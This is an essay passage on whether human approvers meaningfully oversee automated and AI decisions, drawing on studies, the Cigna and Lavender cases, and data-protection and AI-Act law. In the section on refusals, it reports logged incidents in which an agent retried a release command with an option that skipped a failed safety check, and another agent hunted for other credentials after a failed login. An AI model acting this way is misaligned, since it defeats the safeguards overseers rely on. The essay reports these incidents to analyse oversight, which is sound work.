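Access to the image very probably still matters. A radiologist who saw only the AI's rating could only accept it or guess. But none of these studies withheld the image, so we cannot tell from them how much it contributed. The test sets also contained far more cancers and AI errors than routine screening does, and the readers knew that no patient was waiting for the result.

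People can also trust an AI system too little. Pranav Rajpurkar described a study at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their performance on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them, because they gave its output too little weight. An independent source helps only if the approver can tell when to prefer it.

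### Who knows more, the person or the machine?

Whether people can tell if an AI is right seems to depend on how much they know about the task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an approver does.

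On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better.

One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews knew little that could help them check the AI's answer, so they were often wrong when they overruled it.

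Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) reached a similar result in an update covering generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 comparisons because most of the experiments had not tested the AI by itself.

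The shortfall is not inevitable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) asks whether the losses partly reflect how researchers run these experiments, particularly whether participants learn how their decisions turned out. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than the model alone, which was right 71% of the time. Even on questions the model could not solve alone, they did better with it than without it, so they were not just copying its answers. The paper attributes this to a skill that includes drawing out useful information and checking for errors.

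Averages like these also treat a needless refusal and a missed danger as equally bad.

### Reviewing an agent's code

Programmers who review an agent's code can examine and run it, and they have a written description of what it should do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks despite containing a hidden defect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

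Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had done some checking. In 6 cases they relied on the automatic checks alone, and in another 23 their own checks were too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they did not realise what it meant.

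In one billing task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total, but it ignored them. Running the supplied example might not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider how the program might fail, and the agent's account of its work is unlikely to suggest it.

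Knowledge of programming helped reviewers fix defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident, so a company could not identify the weaker reviewers by asking how sure they were.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had seen one correct piece of work in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks.

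The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects, some of which were much easier to find than others. Programmers reviewing their own company's code may know it better than the participants knew the code they were given, or may be more tired of reading it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

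### Explanations and AI critics

An agent can also explain its plan, but the explanation gives the approver independent knowledge only if it leads them to something they can check without relying on the agent. Otherwise, the approver may feel better informed but still has only the agent's account.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising an agent's work for people who had to decide whether its answer was correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because the tasks differed between displays and only twelve people took part. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible process can still contain a bad step, and the flowchart showed the overall process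 more clearly than it showed that step.

In a final study, twelve other people used a display that combined the best features. They judged 77% of the answers correctly, compared with 73% on the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the ordinary display. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, so when the record was wrong, the tick repeated the agent's mistake in a more persuasive form.

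The list of assumptions was more promising, and some participants used it to find errors. If the valve ticket had included the line "assumes this pipe supplies only the taps", the manager would have known what to look up in the engineer's drawings.

Larger studies have found mixed results on whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but their 2026 update linked explanations to greater improvement over people working alone. They call the newer result exploratory because experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways. Even if explanations improve average performance, they may not protect people from bad advice. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted parts of the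 image did not significantly reduce this loss.

A separate AI system could act as a critic and look for faults in the plan. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on critics and similar aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. How much a critic adds depends on what it can read. A critic that sees only the valve ticket can ask whether the pipe has other uses but can't find out. With access to the engineer's drawings, it can tell the manager about the sprinklers.

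Using a different model as the critic is sensible but does not guarantee an independent check. For their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI agent from another model family audit the agents that did the work. The auditor mostly agreed with them, but the researchers warned that models from different families may make similar errors.

### Debate

Debate extends criticism by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. Each system is meant to expose the other's errors, including ones the person would not have found alone.

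Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate between AI models improves people's judgments, in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and roughly half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Reading the debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

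Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Most approval requests are closer to the single-adviser setup, because the approver reads one account and nobody argues against the plan.

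After a debate, people were still wrong about four times in ten. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one claim helped people judge a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change could easily be due to chance. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly improved little after a debate, and some did worse.

Carro and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. These results make sense if debate works mainly by passing the debaters' information to the judge. Debate would then give an approver much better access to what the AI systems know, but not to facts that neither system has.

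Oversight may also become less reliable as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

Suppose two copies of the maintenance agent debated the valve order using a drawing that left out the sprinkler branch. One might argue that closing the valve saves money, and the other that the tenants could lose their hot water. Their disagreement might help the manager make a better decision about the hot water. To learn about the sprinklers, the manager would need to see the engineer's drawings or hear from a debater that had read them.

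## Whether approvers can refuse: volume, time pressure and replacement

Even if the engineer's drawings are correct and one click away, the manager needs time to open them and a realistic chance to say no. If the manager refuses, the valve has to stay open. Most of the evidence on these points comes from programming, health insurance and war, where people may approve hundreds or thousands of requests in a day.

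### How much time each approval gets

An approver who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has 72 seconds for each. If opening the drawings, finding the valve and tracing the pipe takes five minutes, the approver can check 96 requests and has no time left to read the other 304.

The average is a little misleading because approvers don't have to spend the same time on every request. An approver who spends 10 seconds on each of 380 simple requests has almost 21 minutes for each of the other 20. That is sensible, but the approver has to know which 20 need attention. The valve order would have been among the 380 because the agent labeled it "routine". So a heavy workload makes approvers depend on the planner's sorting, even if they have access to independent facts.

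Refusing also tends to take longer than approving. If an approval takes one click and a refusal requires a ten-minute written explanation, each refusal takes as long as handling about eight other requests.

### Programmers and permission requests

The best measurements come from programmers who use Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report, says that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so they are weak evidence that the rate rose.

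They also leave out people who have stopped approving. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Experienced users switch on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, although Anthropic notes that some may be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

An acceptance rate of 97% does not by itself show that users click without reading, because good requests would also produce a high rate. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would accept 99.9%, more than real users accept. Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many users click without reading, and many may well do so.

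Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are clearly able to say no. But besides getting different amounts of attention, the two kinds of request differ in how easy they are to judge. Users can check a plan against what they want built, while far fewer can tell at a glance what a long command will do. Rejecting a plan may also only mean asking for changes.

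Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Some testers may not have understood the command, so they lacked knowledge rather than time or energy. That cannot easily explain the decline, since people rarely forget what a command does within an afternoon. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the decline may reflect who was still clicking, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had less to lose than most programmers because they were not working on their own projects.

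If the testers refused 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which real users refuse requests in general, their D would be about 0.11 overall. After 50 requests it would be about 0.02, meaning they would barely be distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 the company made that check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing the requests that users had answered. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the change was safe, but the difference is large. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if such changes are rare enough for people to stay alert.

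### Insurance doctors who sign denials

Unlike a programmer, who often has to clean up the damage after approving a bad command, an insurance doctor who signs a bad denial leaves the patient with the bill. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected claims for relatively cheap tests and treatments. Software compared each procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

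According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors would "click and submit" and could deny 50 claims in 10 seconds. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending even 72 seconds on each of those would have taken 2,420 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

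Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the process, told ProPublica that it was meant to prevent payment for unneeded or harmful care. If the list was good, a careful doctor would also have signed most of the denials, so the number of signatures does not show that the denials were wrong. But a doctor who signs 50 at once cannot notice a patient the list does not fit.

Nick van Terheyden may have been such a patient. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid.

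Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Patients sued, and in 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. At that stage, the court had to take most of the patients' allegations as true. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

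The ruling does not establish what the doctors did. Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna gave unrebutted evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary. In a *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

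By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027.

Even by Cigna's account, the doctors seem to have looked mostly at the facts the software had already compared. More time would have let them catch a software error, such as a misapplied policy. They would also have needed the medical file to recognise a patient who was an exception to the policy.

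### Target approval in Gaza

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender* that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

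That check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. An approval rate would be informative here, because an officer who approves almost every name on a list with that error rate cannot be catching many of the errors.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the military also said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets.

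The two accounts are partly compatible, since a rule can require independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on a target. Even if Lavender is only a database, it largely determines the decision when the officer sees little more than a name from it. To judge how much control officers had, we would need records of what they opened, how long they took and how many targets they refused.

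Outsiders do not have those records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems, but that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes Lavender's ratings as problematic and risky, and examines the system's grounds for suspecting someone. An officer would have to consider those grounds too, which is hardly possible in 20 seconds.

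### Pressure short of duress

No court would treat a tired programmer or a hurried doctor as acting under duress. These approvers were legally free to refuse, so they could not avoid guilt by pointing to their workload. But the comparison with criminal law is limited, because a workload that cuts the chance of a refusal from 17% to 5% weakens an approver's control even though it isn't duress.

Quotas are one source of pressure. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Such a scorecard can pressure doctors even if their employer never threatens them, because a doctor who opened the files would fall behind colleagues who did not, and the scorecard would show only the slower pace.

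Companies may also penalise refusals without a policy of doing so. A needless refusal causes a delay that can be traced to the approver, while a bad approval often causes no visible harm. A building can go months without sprinklers before there is a fire. If one in ten bad plans led to an accident, the approver who stopped about 200 good plans in 10,000 and let 6 bad ones through would face up to 200 complaints about delays and probably one accident at most. Most of the feedback would therefore encourage that person to approve more, even if the company treated every complaint fairly.

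Defaults can be even more powerful. Suppose the valve order goes ahead at five o'clock unless the manager objects, and the manager is in a meeting until six. The system gives the manager only an opportunity to object and doesn't wait for approval, but the company might still record the order as approved.

Approvers create similar defaults for themselves. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some of these commands run without approval. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A user who sets such a rule makes a real decision, but before seeing most of the commands it will cover.

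The opposite default, under which nothing happens until someone answers, protects the approver's power to refuse, but every unanswered request holds up somebody's work. Gusto, a software company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

### What happens after a refusal

Roxin wrote about replaceable people who carry out orders, but approvers can be replaceable too. A refusal may stop one request without preventing the result.

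If the manager refuses to let anyone close the valve, the agent might look for another way to save the same money, such as closing a valve further up the pipe. The manager would then have stopped one work order but still lost the sprinklers. Incidents logged by Anthropic suggest how this could happen. In one, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent could not log in and began searching for other credentials. An agent that works around a failed check may also work around a refusal, though nobody had refused the agents anything in these incidents.

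We often want an agent to look for another route after a refusal. If it responds by choosing a valve that feeds only the taps, the approval step has worked. Anthropic's automatic check therefore lets Claude continue after a block, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to get around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, a person has to step in, or the program ends the run if the agent has no way to ask a user.

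Repeated requests can defeat even a good reviewer. Suppose the system sends each version of a bad plan to a new reviewer who knows nothing about the earlier refusals, and goes ahead as soon as one of them approves. The table shows the chance that the plan gets through:

| Chance that each reviewer refuses | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
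| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Even if each reviewer catches nine bad plans in ten, a system that can ask ten reviewers in turn until one approves will get a bad plan through about two times in three. This assumes that the reviewers decide independently. In practice, someone who remembers refusing the first version will probably refuse the second, and a colleague who can see an earlier refusal has a reason to look harder. The danger is therefore greatest when the system passes on the request without its history.

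Human colleagues can have the same effect without any retrying by software. Cigna had several doctors clearing PxDx cases. If one had insisted on reading every file, the company could presumably have given the cases to the others, so that doctor would have protected some patients only until the others took over.

A refusal that only moves a case to the next doctor doesn't affect any claims. A Cigna doctor's refusal would have achieved more if it had changed how the company handled the whole list. One person rarely has that power, but a refusal that reaches whoever wrote the list can affect thousands of claims.

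### Who takes the blame

Approvers can have little control over what a system does and still be the first people we blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

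One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators' later mistakes depended heavily on the information the panel gave them, though many accounts blamed the operators.

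The Cat King case partly answers this problem, because the German court convicted both the policeman and the two people who had used him. A moral crumple zone forms when an inquiry looks no further than the person most visibly involved. In the Cigna case, the doctors' signatures were on the denial letters, but the patients sued the company, which had written the list and set the pace.

There is a serious case for blaming approvers anyway. People who accept the role, and usually the pay, know that others rely on their signature. If they cannot do the job properly, they can say so or resign. If we excused everyone who was too busy, companies could avoid responsibility by overloading their approvers, and patients would be left with a doctor's signature for which no doctor was accountable.

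This argument is strongest when approvers know that they are not reviewing anything. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds knows that nobody has read the files, but the doctor's title makes it more credible that somebody has. An officer who authorises a bombing after 20 seconds has even more reason to object. On Roxin's view, being replaceable does not excuse the approver either.

The argument is weaker for approvers who don't notice that their attention is failing. A tester who would have caught a dangerous command at the tenth request but missed it at the sixtieth did not choose to be careless. The company that sends the requests can measure that decline across hundreds of people and, unlike the tester, can reduce the number of requests.

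The Uber test driver from 2018 falls somewhere in between. The driver, who had not been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver deserved some blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert for hours while the car mostly drove itself.

A manager with 400 orders a day should tell the company that 72 seconds is not enough to check each one. A manager who says nothing and keeps approving orders shares the blame for the sprinklers. If the manager speaks up and the company changes nothing, most of that blame belongs to the company.

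## How laws on automated decisions and weapons define real human involvement

Some laws restrict a decision, or give people extra rights, only if no human was really involved in making it. Others require human oversight. Lawmakers and courts have therefore had to say what counts as involvement. A manager with 72 seconds for each order, for example, is still a human in the process. Their answers can be compared with the four conditions for control: knowledge from an independent source, freedom to refuse, the power to stop the act, and the use of judgment.

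### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

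Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by letting software decide, having an employee press a button, and saying that a human made the decision.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a related problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

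The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan if the score was too low. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not.

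This resembles the reasoning in *Martin v. Watson*, where a police officer signed the charge but the judges treated the neighbour who had accused Martin as the prosecutor. In both cases the judges attributed the act to whoever had supplied the information, because the person who formally took the final step was in a poor position to check it.

The "draws strongly" test is less useful for assessing what the bank's employees did, since a high refusal rate does not show whether they used judgment. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so a court that found lenders drew less strongly on the score might reach a different result.

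Article 22 is still in force in the EU, but the European Commission has proposed changing it in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but that position is not yet law.

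### What Uber's reviewers did

The judges in the SCHUFA case did not have to examine how any bank employee had handled the woman's application. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked much more closely at human reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Software had flagged the drivers. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had then reviewed the evidence, and that two members had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

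The appeal judges, however, found that the human part of the process was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had given the drivers a chance to respond before closing their accounts.

The second point matters because hearing the driver would have given the reviewer a source independent of the software. A driver accused of taking a detour to raise the fare may know that the road was closed, a fact that a reviewer in another country would not find in the software's fraud signals.

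The ruling also put the burden of proof on Uber, which lost because it could not show that the reviewers had done more than click without reading. That seems right, since only Uber had the records. But the ruling does not establish that this is all the reviewers did. The judges also did not measure how often the reviewers rejected a false alarm, and a highly qualified reviewer could still approve everything.

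### The British and Californian definitions

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change, which took effect in February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

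The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count. Profiling is a sensible factor to include because it directs attention to how much the software contributed, but it does not show what the human did. An employee who spends an hour checking the software's profile may be doing a better job than one who gets no profile and guesses.

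The British test also matters less than the EU one. Companies in the UK may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

California's privacy regulator has written a more exact definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and a business avoids them if a human is involved in the decision. To count, that person must:

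- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

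The requirement to consider "other information" is the most valuable part. A manager who reads only the agent's ticket would not meet it. But the rule does not specify where the information must come from, so a second report by the same software might be enough. The requirement also depends on somebody knowing what is relevant. A manager who does not know that the valve affects the sprinklers has no reason to think that the fire-safety drawings are relevant.

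An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have been closer to the SCHUFA ruling. The final version gives a business a strong reason to put a person at the end of the process, but less reason to check whether that person catches errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 22 and the California rules apply when no human is involved in a decision. The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

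The first paragraph requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the third, oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to adopt, or do both.

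The fourth paragraph describes what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Would it have helped the manager with the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems | Perhaps, if the provider had warned that the agent does not know what each pipe supplies |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A little, though awareness does not supply the missing fact |
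| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | No, because the ticket was easy to understand |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Only if the manager had a reason to refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Only if someone knew the sprinklers were off |

Clause (b) is unusual because it names a psychological problem and requires providers to help people with it. A warning is unlikely to be enough, because the programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code were warned about the automatic checks and still missed most of the hidden defects.

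When an agent acts through other people, clause (e) requires more than a stop button on the software, because a safe state has to include the work the agent has already set in motion. For example, stopping the maintenance agent after the plumber has closed the valve would leave the valve closed.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The article does not specify that this support includes enough time or protection from pressure. It could be read that way, which would bring the Act closer to requiring freedom to refuse, but it gives no clear protection to a manager who loses a bonus for refusing an order.

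A separate duty to promote AI literacy is weaker because the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The same regulation postponed Article 14. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that buys a hiring system in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14 for it.

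It is also unclear whether the maintenance agent would be high-risk. A system can fall into that category if it is a "safety component" of a regulated product. The 2026 changes exclude software used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or automation, but include software whose failure would endanger health and safety. A provider who thinks of the agent as a way to cut water bills might assume it is excluded without considering the sprinklers, the same oversight that led to the ticket being marked "routine".

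### Two people checking one match

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A false match could do some of the most harm in police, migration, border control and asylum work, but EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement there if they consider it disproportionate.

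Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. It could also stay close to 20% if they work separately but see the same blurred photograph and the same high match score, since whatever misled one would probably mislead the other.

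The Act requires separate verification but does not require the reviewers to use separate evidence. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the reviewers may come from the same organisation and one may be the person operating the system. Uber's reviewers in Kraków also worked under a two-person rule, but the Amsterdam judges still found too little evidence of real human involvement. The biometric check would be much stronger if one reviewer had to look for evidence the software had not used, such as proof that the person was in another city that day.

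### Judgment over the use of force

Military rules tend to use vaguer terms. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. American officials have said that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that judgment over the use of force differs from control over the weapon.

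This distinction has a reasonable basis. A system that shoots down incoming rockets may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot, so the commander exercises judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to switch it on. If the commander understands how the system behaves and what else is in the sky, that decision can meet the four conditions better than a hurried approval would.

To support such decisions, the directive requires realistic testing, training, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These requirements are substantial, but they concern the weapon and the institution more than the person on duty. The word "appropriate" leaves the department to decide how much human judgment is enough.

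The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A target list such as Lavender's would probably fall outside that definition, because an officer approves each name. The definition depends on whether a person selects the target, so it treats an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name the same as one who examines the intelligence for a day.

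International talks have not produced a stricter rule. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to start negotiating binding limits on autonomous weapons in 2026. They met in Geneva in November for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states backed binding rules at the halfway point. But agreements under the convention require consensus, so any country can block one.

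*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

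The countries agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. More than a decade of talks has not produced a binding rule, so the agreement offers little to anyone looking for a legal definition of meaningful human control.

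### The rules compared

The table sets the rules against the four conditions. It leaves out the UN talks, which have not yet produced a rule to compare.

| Rule | Knowledge from an independent source | Freedom to refuse | Power to stop the act | Use of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as courts have applied it | Not in the text; the Amsterdam judges considered reviewers' knowledge and whether drivers had a say | Not mentioned | Implied, since a human must affect the decision | Amsterdam judges expected evidence of real review |
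| UK Article 22A | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful", with profiling as a factor |
| California | Other relevant information required, but not from an independent source | Not mentioned | Authority to make or change the decision | Analysis required, but no measure of its quality |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understanding of the system and its output, but no independent facts | Partly, through "authority" and "support" | Override and stop functions | Competence, training and awareness of automation bias |
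| EU two-person biometric check | Separate verification, but not separate evidence | Partly, through "authority" | Both people must confirm | Two judgments required, but no measure of their quality |
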